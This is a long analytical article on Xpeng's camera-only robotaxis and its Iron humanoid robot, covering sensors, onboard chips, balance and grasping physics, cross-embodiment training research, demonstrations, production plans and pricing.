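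Xpeng has another reason to leave lidar off its robotaxis, one that most of its rivals lack. It trains its driving model on camera recordings from private cars. A robotaxi with lidar would produce a kind of data that those recordings don't contain, so Xpeng would have to collect much of its training material again. Using only cameras allows the robotaxis and private cars to share a model so closely.

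One argument for lidar is that it measures distance directly, while a model using only cameras has to estimate it from images. The estimate may be wrong for objects that were rare in its training data, such as a pale overturned lorry against a bright sky. Lidar detects a reflection from the lorry even if the software doesn't recognise it, and also works in the dark. Cameras and lidar also tend to fail in different conditions. Low sun can dazzle several cameras at once, just as a software error can disable two identical computers, so a second type of sensor is a better backup than more cameras.

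Supporters of cameras can reply that lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so a robotaxi needs an excellent vision model anyway. Rain and fog also scatter laser light, and when sensor readings conflict, the software has to choose between them. This last objection is fairly weak, because a conflict is a useful warning that the car should slow down.

Maps let a car anticipate a junction hidden behind a bus, but somebody has to survey every street and record every change. XPENG argues that VLA 2.0's ability to handle unfamiliar places will support deployment in other cities and countries. That ability matters much more to a company that wants to sell robotaxis to partners around the world than to an operator in one city, which can keep its map current with recordings from its own fleet.

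Cost is also a weaker argument against extra sensors in robotaxis than in private cars. Suppose lidar and other extra sensors cost 30,000 yuan per car. Over five years at 20 trips a day, a robotaxi makes 36,500 trips, so the sensors add about 0.8 yuan to each. If safety staff cost 200,000 yuan per car each year, they add 27 yuan per trip. The sensors would pay for themselves if they let the operator remove the staff two months sooner. In a cheap private car, the same 30,000 yuan might be a fifth or a quarter of the price.

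Geely, another Chinese carmaker, has chosen lidar. Electrek reports that its EVA Cab has 43 sensors, two Nvidia Thor-U chips rated at a combined 1,400 TOPS, and no driver's seat. Geely plans to deploy it in 2027 through CaoCao Mobility, which already runs a ride-hailing network in 60 cities. The two projects could be a good test of Xpeng's approach if both companies publish their collisions and remote interventions per million kilometres on similar roads.

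### Xpeng and the established operators

Xpeng has years less experience than China's largest robotaxi companies. The fleet figures below are from The Next Web and date from spring 2026, so the fleets are probably larger now.

| Company | Fleet in spring 2026 | Area of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | More than 1,000 | 22 cities |
| Pony.ai | 1,446, with 3,000 planned by the end of the year | Includes Guangzhou |
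| WeRide | More than 1,000 | More than 30 cities in 11 countries |
| Xpeng | First production car built in May | Guangzhou |

Baidu's Apollo Go was providing 250,000 rides a week by late 2025, according to Electrek. At that rate, it completes as many trips in 80 minutes as Xpeng did in its employee trials, and could reach the 300,000 trips in the example above in less than nine days. Baidu can therefore measure rare failures that Xpeng can't yet measure at all. The number of trips doesn't make Apollo Go safe, though, since many trips can reveal a problem, as they did in Wuhan.

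Fleet sizes and ride totals are a poor substitute for safety data. A fair comparison would need figures for collisions, injuries and remote interventions per kilometre driven without a safety driver, on similar roads and with the same definitions. Neither The Next Web nor Electrek gives such figures for any of the Chinese companies. Guangzhou would be a good place to collect them because Pony.ai operates there as well. Xpeng will also be competing there with a company that is already profitable at city level.

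Xpeng's advantage is in manufacturing. The established companies have mostly added sensors and computers to other manufacturers' cars, while Xpeng installs everything on its own production line. Brian Gu told Reuters in April that the company would probably build hundreds to thousands of robotaxis over the next 12 to 18 months. That is a small number for a carmaker. A thousand robotaxis would need 4,000 Turing chips, less than half a percent of the nearly one million Xpeng hoped to ship in 2026. Robotaxis will therefore do little to spread the chip's design cost for some time.

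### Selling robotaxis to other companies' fleets

Xpeng will supply the vehicles and driving software, and partners will handle the local service, according to 每经网's *何小鹏：小鹏首款Robotaxi定制车型YOYO-01将于2027年发布* (2026). The company doesn't intend to run large fleets itself and expects to earn money from hardware, technology services and a share of fares. Using partners spares Xpeng the expense of depots, cleaning and charging in every city, and the partners can deal with local regulators, as Gasgoo's *XPENG Robotaxi Launches Internal Employee Testing* (2026) explains.

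Amap, Alibaba's mapping platform, is the first partner. Passengers are to book the robotaxi in Amap's app. He Xiaopeng said at the Paris Motor Show in October that Xpeng was talking to several European platforms.

Partners will want to know what a robotaxi earns and costs before they buy a fleet. Xpeng is therefore measuring in Guangzhou how much of the day its cars are in use, how efficiently it can dispatch them and what the service costs. It plans to offer partners a complete package in 2027. To be convincing, the results would have to count the cost of remote staff and of any employee still in the car, and be based on fares well above 1 yuan.

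The arrangement also divides responsibility. If a robotaxi hits a cyclist, the cause may be the model, a worn brake that the partner failed to replace, or a remote operator's bad advice. Xpeng will need the partner's recordings to determine the cause, and the partner will need assurance that Xpeng will pay for faults in its software. A company that runs its own fleet can investigate without first negotiating for access to data.

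The YOYO-01 may suit this business better than the current robotaxi. The family version of the GX costs about $58,000, according to Electrek, which makes it an expensive way to carry one or two people across a city. A smaller or simpler vehicle could lower the cost per trip, though 快科技's report on the YOYO-01 gives neither its size nor its price. But a purpose-built design would share fewer parts with Xpeng's private cars, so the company could lose some of the savings from shared production.

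He Xiaopeng wants individuals and small firms to earn money with robotaxis too, where the law permits. An owner might buy one and let a platform send it passengers. Xpeng could then sell cars without waiting for large fleet orders, but every owner would have to keep the cameras clean, the tyres sound and the software current. Somebody would also need to inspect each car regularly, because there would be no driver to notice a fault at the start of a shift.

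黄 reports that Xpeng expects large-scale growth to begin abroad in 2028. Fares and drivers' wages are higher in many foreign cities than in Guangzhou, so replacing a driver can save more there. But foreign regulators may not accept Chinese trial results, and each new country has unfamiliar signs, road markings and driving habits. Xpeng would have to build its driverless record abroad almost from zero, starting with a supervised system that European authorities have not yet approved.

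## Moving the chip and the models into a humanoid robot

A robotaxi's computer controls little beyond the steering, motor and brakes, and it has to avoid collisions, but Xpeng's humanoid robot, Iron, has to touch things to be useful. Iron is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 62 kilograms and will work within arm's reach of strangers. It could fall on them, because a standing humanoid needs constant small corrections to stay upright.

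### A body with 76 degrees of freedom

A degree of freedom is one independent way of moving, so a neck that nods, tilts and turns has three. Iron has 76 degrees of freedom, including 21 in each hand, three in the neck and nine in the waist and hips, according to 智东西's *小鹏最新人形机器人来了！今年研发花了30亿，明年1月量产* (2026). That leaves 22 for the arms and the rest of the body.

If a computer could only move each control forward, move it back or hold it still, a car with one control for steering and one for speed would have nine possible combinations at any moment, while Iron would have about 10³⁶. No chip can compare that many, so the control software has to learn the few that make up a step or a grip.

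Iron has four cameras, an ultrasonic obstacle sensor and nine microphones. It also has more than 1,500 touch points, covering over 80% of the most important areas of its hands, arms, buttocks, legs and feet. About half are probably in the hands, since each hand has 375 touch sensors, according to 快科技's *小鹏IRON人形机器人配备1:1灵巧手* (2026).

Touch adds very little data. If every sensing point in the skin sent two bytes a thousand times a second, together they would produce 3 megabytes a second. Four two-megapixel cameras taking 30 images a second would produce about 720 megabytes a second. The hard part is reacting to touch in time and interpreting patterns of pressure, because engineers have far fewer recordings of touch than of images.

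The battery limits how much computing Iron can do. 凤凰网 reports that the solid-state battery stores more than 300 watt-hours per kilogram, 30% more than a conventional lithium battery of the same weight. Xpeng says Iron can work for an hour and a half after charging for 20 minutes, but it has not published the battery's capacity. If the three Turing chips together draw between 120 and 390 watts, an estimate based on Nvidia's comparable robot module, they use between 180 and 585 watt-hours in an hour and a half. Iron would need 0.6 to 2 kilograms of battery to power them for that long.

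### "Strong edge, weak cloud"

Xpeng uses the phrase "strong edge, weak cloud" for running Iron's models on the robot's own chips, with "edge" meaning the device itself. According to 东方财富网, the reasons are faster responses, privacy and lower running costs.

Balance clearly has to stay on the robot. Treat Iron as a stiff pole with its weight concentrated 0.9 metres above its ankles. If it starts from rest with a small lean θ₀ and nothing corrects it, the lean after t seconds is

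θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(3.3t),

where 3.3 is the square root of gravity (9.8 m/s²) divided by the height. A lean of two degrees becomes about five degrees in half a second and 27 degrees in a full second. A good connection may return an answer in 50 milliseconds, but the Wi-Fi in a crowded shop can occasionally stall for a second.

Conversation is less urgent, since a visitor won't mind waiting a second for an answer. Xpeng could therefore run the language model in a data centre, and its reasons for running it on the robot instead must be mainly privacy and cost.

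Privacy matters because Iron can recognise a returning customer and connect them with an earlier conversation. Processing images on the robot avoids the need to send video of every shop visitor to a data centre, and Iron has its own security key to protect private data. But *XPENG showcases eight IRON robots at Auto Guangzhou* (Monika, 2026) reports that the robot's multimodal model, IRON VLM, also uses the internet to look up product information. Xpeng has not specified which data leave the robot. A robot in another shop also can't use a memory stored only in the first robot, and copying memories between robots would reduce privacy.

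Even at 390 watts for 20 hours a day, Iron's chips would use 7.8 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 6 yuan at an assumed price of 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A data centre would charge for its processors as well as its electricity, but each processor can serve many robots in turn, while Iron's chips sit idle when the shop is empty. Onboard computing is therefore cheapest for a busy robot with cheap chips, and Xpeng may get its chips cheaply because its cars need so many of them.

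Heat is the main disadvantage. At 390 watts, the chips would release about as much heat inside Iron's padded body as four people give off sitting still. Xpeng keeps the robot's palms between 25 and 40°C with air ducts and temperature control. He Xiaopeng wants them to feel neither icy in winter nor hot in summer, because most people are afraid to put their hand in a robot's. 快科技 does not report how Iron cools its chips or how warm its chest gets.

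### Fetching a book

If a visitor asks Iron to bring a book from a table across the room, Xpeng's system divides the work among separate models for planning, understanding, navigation and manipulation, with whole-body control and a safety monitor alongside them.

The nine microphones locate the voice from up to about five metres away. IRON VLM combines the words with camera images to identify which book the visitor means. The planner breaks the request into steps: walk to the table, pick up the book, walk back and hand it over. One Turing chip has run a language model at just over 20 tokens a second, so a plan of 40 tokens would take about two seconds.

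Iron makes a map by walking around the room once, and can then use it without a network connection. The navigation model plans a path between the people in the room. If something blocks the way, Iron can ask staff for help. On stairs, two cameras detect the edges of the steps, and a world model predicts the shape of the ground so that the robot can choose where to put its feet.

The book is lying flat, so Iron can't get its fingers underneath. A good manipulation model would slide it to the edge of the table first. The hand then has to squeeze hard enough to hold it. If the thumb and fingers press on opposite sides with force F, the grip holds when

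2μF ≥ mg,

where μ measures the friction between hand and cover, m is the book's mass and g is gravity. A one-kilogram book needs a force of about 10 newtons if μ is 0.5, but 20 if a glossy cover halves the friction. A camera can't measure friction directly. A touch sensor can detect that the book has begun to slip, and the hand can tighten its grip before the book falls.

Each of Iron's arm joints can also sense a turning force (torque) below 0.03 newton-metres, 智东西 reports. A single sheet of A4 paper held 60 centimetres from the joint would produce about that much, although the arm's own movement would probably hide so small a signal. The sensing should be more useful for detecting when the book has caught on something.

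Lifting the book at arm's length moves the robot's centre of gravity forward by about a centimetre, and whole-body control has to lean the body back to compensate. When handing the book over, Iron has to detect the visitor's pull before letting go, or the book will drop.

If a task like this has five steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, about one request in ten will fail. Detecting and retrying failed steps may therefore improve the robot more than raising each step's success rate by another percentage point.

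### Stopping without falling

The safety monitor must be able to interrupt all of this. Iron's version of automatic emergency braking can stop it in as little as one second. If Iron is walking at one metre a second and slows down evenly, it travels another half a metre before stopping. People in a shop often stand closer than that, so Iron also needs to limit the harm when it touches somebody. 凤凰网 lists contact-force control and a function that reacts within milliseconds to keep fingers from getting trapped. A rear camera and the ultrasonic sensor detect people behind the robot.

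If somebody pushes Iron, it first tries to regain its balance without dropping what it is holding. If it can't, it bends its knees to soften the fall, which Xpeng says reduces the impact energy by about 40%. A 62-kilogram robot whose centre of gravity drops 0.8 metres releases about 490 joules, so roughly 290 would remain. That is the same as dropping the whole robot from nearly half a metre, and it could badly injure a small child. After a fall, Iron checks itself and stands up if it finds no serious fault. Otherwise it switches off its power and calls for help.

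A standing humanoid collapses when its power is cut, while a robot on wheels stays where it is. Iron has three separate emergency stops. A safe stop would make the robot crouch before cutting the power, but 凤凰网 doesn't report whether Iron's stops do this.

Iron has two communication channels, so a single broken cable should not cut its chips off from its joints. Neither 凤凰网 nor 东方财富网 mentions a backup computer like the robotaxi's or reports whether the safety monitor has its own processor. If the monitor shares a chip with the large models, one fault could disable both the models and the system meant to catch their mistakes.

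### What Iron takes from the cars

Xpeng's cars give Iron a good deal of its computing and engineering, but almost none of its physical skill.

| Part | What the cars provide | What Iron still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The Turing chip | Cooling and a power supply that fit in a body |
| Inference software | Methods for running large models quickly at low precision | Joint commands that always arrive on time |
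| Data and evaluation | Tools for processing recordings and grading models | New recordings and new measures of success |
| Obstacle braking | Detecting people and stopping for them | Stopping on two legs, and safe contact |
| Testing | Inspection methods and durability tests | Tests for fingers, skin and falls |
| Touch and force | Very little | Sensors, recordings and models |
| Hands | Nothing comparable | Mechanics and skills |
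| Balance | Very little, since a parked car can't fall over | Constant control of the whole body |

The inference software is the least certain of the shared parts. In *TuringPAI*, Xpeng ran a driving model and a robot-arm model on the same type of Nvidia chip, but the accounts of AI Day do not name the software that runs Iron's models on Turing.

Xpeng has not disclosed whether Iron shares any model weights with its cars, though some of its statements suggest that it might. 凤凰网 reports that VLA 3.0, another name for the Turing architecture, will be a common base for both products, but its list of shared abilities does not mention weights. In XPENG's *More than $900 million raised*, He Xiaopeng names a "foundation model for the physical world" as part of the groundwork for mass-producing robots. A foundation model is a large model that engineers adapt to many tasks, so this could mean shared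 weights, or only that the robot team reused a design and a training method.

The clearest example of a model shared between cars and robots is still TuringPAI, a research model whose driving and robot-arm versions started from the same weights. Xpeng has not said that Iron uses it.

### Does learning to drive help a robot?

The phone and car maker Xiaomi has tested this directly. In *MiMo-Embodied*, Xiaomi's Embodied Intelligence Team (2025) trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters for both driving and robotics. The team trained it first on robotics data, then on a mixture that included driving data, then on written reasoning, and finally by trial and error on questions whose answers software could check.

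The team evaluated it on 17 robot tests and 12 driving tests. The robot tests covered spatial understanding, task planning and affordances, which are the possible uses of an object or place, such as lifting a pan by its handle. The team also trained simpler versions for comparison. The table gives their average scores out of 100.

| Training added to the base model | Affordances | Space | Planning | All robot tests | Driving |
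|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot data only | 58.9 | 61.0 | 44.6 | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Driving data only | 26.3 | 56.3 | 39.3 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.6 | 62.0 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in four stages | 65.6 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 63.7 | 63.3 |

Driving data alone made the model worse at robot tasks. Its spatial understanding score rose by one point, but its score for affordances, or how objects can be used, fell by more than 12. Driving data shows few objects to grasp, such as handles, and a model trained on only one kind of data tends to lose abilities it learned from other kinds. If Xpeng simply adapted its car model for Iron, the robot might start with a similar weakness.

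Driving data helped when the model also had robot data. The average robot score rose from 57.4 to 59.2, and planning improved most, by about six points. The model trained on both drove slightly worse than the one trained only on driving. *MiMo-Embodied* reports that the team kept the amount of training about equal, so the mixed model probably saw fewer driving examples, which could explain its worse driving.

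The four-stage version was the best at everything, and the Xiaomi team concludes that driving and robotics strengthen each other. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the final version also had reasoning and trial-and-error training that the simpler versions lacked. To isolate the effect of combining the two fields, the team would have to put a driving-only model and a robot-only model through the same four stages.

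MiMo-Embodied was also competitive with specialised driving models, so training on robot tasks evidently didn't prevent it from driving well. On NAVSIM, a public test of route planning from a single camera image, it scored 91.0 after further training, compared with 90.4 for ReCogDrive, a driving model of about the same size.

The model answers questions and marks points on images, but it doesn't move joints. When asked to pick up a pink spoon, it marks the handle, and another system has to carry out the movement. Xiaomi's result supports sharing a model for planning and scene understanding, but it provides no evidence about controlling hands. The team says its next step is models that produce movements.

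Models that do produce movements have trouble even switching between cars. In *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs*, Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that have to work with unfamiliar camera arrangements. Adding recordings from more vehicles did not necessarily improve driving, even with arrangements the model had already seen. It helped to also train the model to locate objects on the ground as if seen from above, a view that is the same wherever the cameras are mounted.

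An exercise like this might help Xpeng too. Its cars have seven cameras fixed around a rigid body, while Iron has four, including some on a head that turns and bobs with each step. But a map of the floor would be much the same for both machines, so navigation, which is also the example He Xiaopeng gives, is a sensible skill to transfer first.

For hands and arms, other robots are the more promising source of data. *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that trains the movement-producing part of a model before connecting it to vision and language. This part first learns how movements normally unfold over time from recordings of several kinds of robot, without images or instructions. In 13 tasks, some simulated and some on real machines, the complete model then learned faster and succeeded more often than one without this preparation. The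 gain was especially large in real tasks with few recordings.

Xpeng could do the same with recordings of people and of its earlier robots. According to 凤凰网, it already trains Iron's walk on several hundred million frames of human movement. At 30 frames a second, 300 million frames would be about 2,800 hours, or 1% of the driving recordings behind X-Foresight. But the driving recordings contain no footsteps, so the smaller collection is far more useful for learning to walk.

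### The robot data factory

Xpeng gathers much of the missing data in its robot data factory, which covers more than 250 scenes and 15 types of job. Real robots also practise there so Xpeng can keep training contact, manipulation and whole-body control.

According to 孙, He Xiaopeng told investors in November that even a capable model will not do physical work reliably without hardware and feedback from real surroundings, such as touch and pressure. He was answering a question about AI companies moving into robotics, so the argument also favours Xpeng. But it is largely right for a task like holding a glossy book, because neither a car nor a video records how the cover feels.

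The case for touch sensing is weaker for simpler tasks. Robot arms with plain grippers can pick up many objects using cameras alone, and some researchers expect robots to learn much of what they need from large amounts of video. Touch should matter most when an object is fragile or slippery, or when the hand blocks the camera's view.

Each source of data in the factory has a different weakness. First-person video of people working is cheap, but it doesn't record how hard they press, and human hands don't move exactly like Iron's. Steering a real robot by remote control gives Xpeng recordings from the right body and sensors. But the operator may not feel what the robot touches, so the recordings can include clumsy grips that someone using their own hands would have corrected at once. Simulation can produce a huge number of examples, but soft skin, loose cloth and friction are hard to simulate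 accurately.

Recording data with robots is also slow. If 100 people each produced five useful hours a day, they would need 560 working days to match the 280,000 hours of driving that Xpeng used for X-Foresight. Customers' cars can record that much in days, at no labour cost. If the 100 people worked 250 days a year and split their time evenly over 250 scenes, each scene would get 500 hours a year, about as much as the robot-arm version of TuringPAI used for its general robot training.

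Changing the robot's body can also make Xpeng's older data less useful. The November 2025 version of Iron had 82 degrees of freedom, with 22 in each hand, according to 智东西. The current version has 76, with 21 in each hand. The older recordings still show how to approach a cup, but their finger commands no longer match the hand exactly. Xpeng can convert some of them, and a model trained on data from several robot bodies would be less affected by the change. Settling on one hand design would still make each hour of recording more useful.

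### What Iron did in November 2026

On 24 November, the day before AI Day, Xpeng released a video of Iron in a mock-up of a home. The robot grasped a book, poured wine into a glass and plugged itself in to charge. According to 王, Xpeng said Iron did this without preset programs or hidden human intervention, using large models to interpret the instructions and produce the movements.

These tasks are harder than walking or waving. Pouring requires the robot to keep adjusting the bottle as it gets lighter, and plugging in requires precise alignment. But a video can leave out failures. If Iron succeeded in one attempt out of five, a crew that filmed 20 attempts would have about a 99% chance of recording at least one success. 王 does not say how many attempts Iron made.

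At AI Day, Iron picked up a microphone and gave a speech in Chinese and English. According to 新京报, it told an audience of more than 2,000 that it was nervous but nobody could tell, because it did not yet have a blushing function. Xinhua's *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON takes the stage* (2026) also describes a live exchange between Iron and He Xiaopeng. Journalists then asked whether Iron or He Xiaopeng was cleverer and where in Britain the robot would like to travel.

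The speech is weak evidence of intelligence, since anyone could have written it in advance. The answers are better evidence if Xpeng didn't know the questions. 凤凰网 describes the questions as open and unprepared, but it doesn't say how Xpeng chose the journalists. Chatbots have answered such questions well for years, so the new achievement is running the model on the robot's own chips while the robot stands and gestures.

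He Xiaopeng asked Iron about the colour of his clothes, which could have tested the robot's vision, but accounts of its answer differ. 凤凰网 reports that Iron identified the colour. 凤凰网科技 reports that Iron called the outfit "professional and appropriate", a description that fits almost anyone in a suit and so doesn't show that Iron could see him. Both reports could be true if Iron's full answer included both remarks.

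Xpeng says that the stage conversation was neither recorded in advance nor remotely controlled. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that the company made a similar claim in September, when an Iron walked off the production line. In *XPeng puts humanoid robot production line into operation*, Wu (2026) reports that He Xiaopeng has promised robots that need no remote control. No outside tester has confirmed the claims about the stage or the home video. The claims also do not rule out rehearsal, since a robot can cross a stage autonomously after practising on it many times.

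On 27 November, Xpeng put eight Irons to work at the Guangzhou motor show, where they welcomed visitors, led tours of its stand and explained the cars. This was a better test than appearing on stage because the robots had to deal with strangers in a noisy hall. Eight robots working for six hours would also accumulate 48 hours of experience in a day. How much those hours show about the robots' abilities depends on how often staff had to step in, which Monika doesn't report.

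快科技 reports that Iron's hand can solve a Rubik's cube, and Xpeng lists 33 kinds of hand movement, including writing and picking up a crisp without breaking it. Yet 智东西 concludes that Iron's practical abilities are still limited to guiding and explaining. He Xiaopeng said that the robot could not yet use many tools and could withstand splashes but not rain. In his view, the biggest challenge of the next two years is combining high quality and safety with the ability to work in varied surroundings.

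### How to test Iron independently

Iron's "strong edge, weak cloud" design makes it unusually easy to rule out remote control. A tester could put the robot in a room that blocks radio signals and ask it to fetch a book. Iron would lose access to online product information, but its speech, planning, navigation and hands should keep working, and if they did, nobody outside the room could be controlling it.

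The tester should choose the room, the books and the wording of the requests, and keep them secret until the test begins. Iron could walk around the room once to map it and then attempt 100 requests. If it completed 90, its true success rate under those conditions would probably be between 83% and 94%. Even that wide range would be more informative than any of the November demonstrations.

A shop would need more than a success rate to judge a robot. Other measures proposed in a DoNews article are the time between faults, the rate of human takeovers, the time needed to recover from a fault and the cost of maintenance. A robot that fails once in ten tries but recovers by itself may be more useful than one that fails once in 50 tries and then needs an engineer.

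Testers should test safety separately. They could use a dummy with force sensors to measure how hard Iron's arm strikes and how tightly its fingers can pinch. They could push the robot while it is carrying something, cover one of its cameras or disconnect a chip, and record whether it stays up, crouches or falls. They should repeat the tests near the end of a 90-minute shift, when the battery is low and the chips have had time to heat up.

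## Manufacturing Iron and giving it work

Tests on one good robot show what Iron's design can do, but not how well the robots customers receive will work. Xpeng opened its Iron production line in Guangzhou on 8 September 2026, and the first robot it produced walked off the line. By then the company had spent eight years on robots and built eight generations of prototypes, some with four legs, according to XPENG (2026). DoNews' *9527号IRON，为什么是何小鹏写给小鹏机器人的"逆袭宣言"* (2026) reports that He Xiaopeng told staff that day that building robots was 20 times harder than building cars.

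### The production line

Xpeng's engineers designed the line, which covers everything from assembling parts to final assembly. 快科技 reports that it has no hoists or conveyor belts, and Xpeng says machines carry out more than 80% of the core processes. Most companies still build humanoids in small batches and partly by hand, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). This approach suits a product whose design keeps changing, because each change can require rebuilding an automated line.

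Iron may have shrunk after the production line opened. In September 快科技 listed it at 178 centimetres and 70 kilograms, while CleanTechnica's *XPENG IRON Autonomously Walks Off Production Line* (2026) listed it at 173 centimetres and 65 kilograms. At AI Day in November it was 170 centimetres and 62 kilograms. Some of these figures may describe older versions. But if the body shrank in under three months, Xpeng had to alter its frame, skin and padding, and perhaps some of the machines that assemble them.

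The automated share is a poor guide to speed, because the slowest step limits a line's output. In September Xpeng was aiming for more than 1,000 robots a month. With 500 working hours in a month, it would have to finish one at least every 30 minutes. If fitting the skin by hand took two hours, Xpeng would need at least four stations for that step.

Xpeng calls Iron the world's first "high-level general-purpose" humanoid to come off an automated line. The claim depends on those qualifiers, because other companies also produce humanoids in quantity. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports 1,000 robots from a pilot plant that opened in January.

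凤凰网 reports that each Iron must pass more than 1,000 automotive-grade tests of the whole robot before leaving the factory. At a minute each, the tests would take almost 17 hours, and Xpeng would need space to test about 33 robots at once. Carmakers usually run their longest tests only on samples, and Xpeng may do the same. Xpeng has also put parts such as the legs and hands through more than ten million test cycles. That figure could be the total for many parts or the number that a single hand survived.

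### What carries over from carmaking

Carmakers know how to choose suppliers, inspect incoming parts and record which part went into which product. If a batch of bearings is faulty, those records let a company recall 40 robots instead of 4,000. By November, Xpeng had signed agreements with the suppliers for Iron's production, according to 孙.

CleanTechnica reports that Iron shares more than 85% of its supply chain with Xpeng's cars. The figure probably counts shared suppliers rather than identical parts, since Iron needs parts that cars don't have, such as fingers. A company that makes small motors for car seats might also make motors for Iron, but it would still have to design and test new ones. The rest of the supply chain could include some of the most expensive parts.

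Joints are hard to make in volume because each robot has so many. If every one of Iron's 76 degrees of freedom had its own motor, 1,000 robots a month would need 76,000 motors. Even if 99.9% of the joints were good, about 7% of robots would have at least one bad joint. If only 99% were good, more than half of the robots would have one. The joints are also small, which leaves little room for error. 智东西 reports that the modules in Iron's arms are smaller than a cola can.

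More than half of those degrees of freedom are in the hands, where the parts are smallest and do the most varied work. The skin has to stretch over every joint without tearing or wrinkling, and a mechanic may have to remove it to reach a broken motor. Checking 1,500 touch points at one second each would take 25 minutes, so the factory has to test many points at a time.

Wu cautions that automotive methods can't be applied to every part of a humanoid and that the real cost of mass production is still unknown.

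### He Xiaopeng takes over, and the dates move

On 10 June 2026, He Xiaopeng told staff in a memo that he would run the robotics department himself. Chen (2026) reports in *From cars to humanoids* that He Xiaopeng had already spent at least one full day a week on robots over the past year. The department's head of product planning, Shi Xiaoxin, had recently resigned for personal career reasons. Xpeng said Iron was still on schedule.

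He Xiaopeng wanted to break down barriers between departments, according to Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng takes direct charge as XPENG robot accelerates toward mass production* (2026). In late May Xpeng had assembled nearly 1,000 employees from manufacturing, algorithms, powertrains and vehicle testing to help with the robot. Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026) reports that by November nearly 10,000 people from the car business were supporting it. If each gave it a tenth of their time, that would equal about 1,000 full-time workers. Few robot start-ups could borrow so many experienced people, but their work on the robot takes time away from the car business.

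The table shows how Xpeng's plans have changed.

| Date of statement | Production | First use at Xpeng | Outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Large-scale by the end of 2026 | No date reported | No date reported |
| June 2026 | Large-scale in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Shops and industrial parks first | 2027 |
| September 2026 | Large-scale by the end of 2026 | Shops and company sites first | 2027 |
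| 16 November 2026 | Hardware preparations under way for the end of 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Second quarter of 2027 |
| 25 November 2026 | Hardware production in January 2027 | First quarter of 2027 | Launch in the second quarter of 2027 |
| About 1 December 2026 | No new date reported | 2027 | Sales in the second half of 2027 |

The lack of a production figure matters more than the slip from December to January, which is minor for such a new product. In September DoNews reported that capacity would reach several thousand robots within the year, but neither Gasgoo nor 智东西 gives a quantity for January, so Xpeng could meet its new date with a few dozen robots. Electrek (2026) made a similar point in September, noting that one robot walking off a line is not mass production.

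王 dates the launch to February, but 凤凰网, 智东西 and Gasgoo all date it to the second quarter, as did He Xiaopeng when he spoke to investors nine days before AI Day. February is probably a mistake, since "second month" and "second quarter" are easy to confuse in Chinese.

He Xiaopeng told investors that Xpeng would introduce the robot to commercial customers in the second quarter. Brian Gu later told CNBC that outside sales would come in the second half of 2027, according to TechNode's *Xpeng plans to sell Turing chips to rival automakers and robotics companies* (2026). Both statements can be right if Xpeng presents the robot in spring and delivers it from summer. Gu's date is the better guide to when customers will start paying, because it is more recent and refers to sales.

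### From tightening screws to greeting customers

Xpeng first tried Iron in its Guangzhou car factory, where the first-generation robot's tasks included sorting parts and installing screws, according to Gulf News' *Meet ‘Iron’*. At AI Day in November 2025, the company backed away from factory work, saying Iron was better suited to hosting, greeting visitors and explaining cars in showrooms, Inside China Auto reports.

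Inside China Auto gives no costs for the factory trial, but He Xiaopeng told investors a year later that industrial jobs demand capable hands at a low cost, while safety and overall design matter more in shops and homes. A car factory can fit a screw with an electric screwdriver on a simple arm, so if it used Iron, it would be paying for legs, a face and soft skin that the job doesn't need.

Hand wear makes the comparison worse. Suppose a hand lasts ten million finger movements. A robot that fits a screw every ten seconds for 20 hours a day, with ten finger movements per screw, makes 72,000 movements a day. It would wear out the hand in under five months. A robot working as a shop guide and making 10,000 movements a day could use the same hand for almost three years.

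Some other carmakers are still pursuing factory work. Xiaomi trained its latest humanoid for about four months in its electric car factory, where the robot installed nuts, sorted panels and folded boxes, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026). The trial shows that the work is possible, but the robot could still cost more than a worker. 宋 (2026), in *小鹏造机器人，没有订单也可以先量产*, for the technology site Huxiu, reports having seen robots work around the clock in factories, but only at loading machines and inspecting quality. Inspection may suit Iron too, because it requires cameras and legs more than fingers. In 2025 Xpeng named the steelmaker Baosteel as a partner for inspection work.

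Iron will start as a shop and tour guide. Xpeng then wants it to train staff, host events and present livestreams, and is exploring having it work in reception and sell medicine at night. Most of these jobs mainly involve talking, which language models already do well. Xpeng also controls its own shops and has staff nearby to help a robot that gets stuck. Iron can learn from real visitors there before anyone outside the company has paid for it.

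But a robot in an Xpeng shop earns money only if it helps sell cars or reduces the staff's work. 宋 argues that this would not prove anyone else would buy one. Another carmaker would hesitate to let a competitor's robot sell its cars and handle its customers' data. Supermarkets and shopping centres are a larger market, but the robot company Galbot opened a robot-staffed kiosk in Beijing in August 2025 and put a robot to work in a FamilyMart shop there in April 2026.

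Xpeng could measure Iron's value by putting robots in some of its shops, chosen at random, and comparing those shops' test drives and sales with the other shops'. It should also give some shops a large screen running the same language model. If shops with the screen sold as many cars as shops with the robot, the robot's body would be adding nothing to sales. The test should last several months, because many people will come once just to see a humanoid.

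Xpeng will soon need outside customers if it reaches its planned capacity. It offered test drives at 732 shops in March, and at 1,000 robots a month it could build one Iron for each shop in less than a month.

### Price, skills and tokens

Xpeng plans to announce Iron's price and fees at the launch. According to Gasgoo, He Xiaopeng says one-off hardware sales wouldn't pay for continued growth, so customers will also subscribe to software and tokens. He wants to sell a standard product to small and medium-sized companies rather than rely on custom projects for large ones. A standard product spreads development costs over more customers, but the robot then has to work in shops that Xpeng's engineers have never seen.

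Charging for tokens makes sense when a model runs in a data centre, because each answer costs the provider money. Iron's models run mainly on chips inside the robot, so the customer has already bought the processor and pays for the electricity. Xpeng could still charge by use, but the fee would mostly pay for development.

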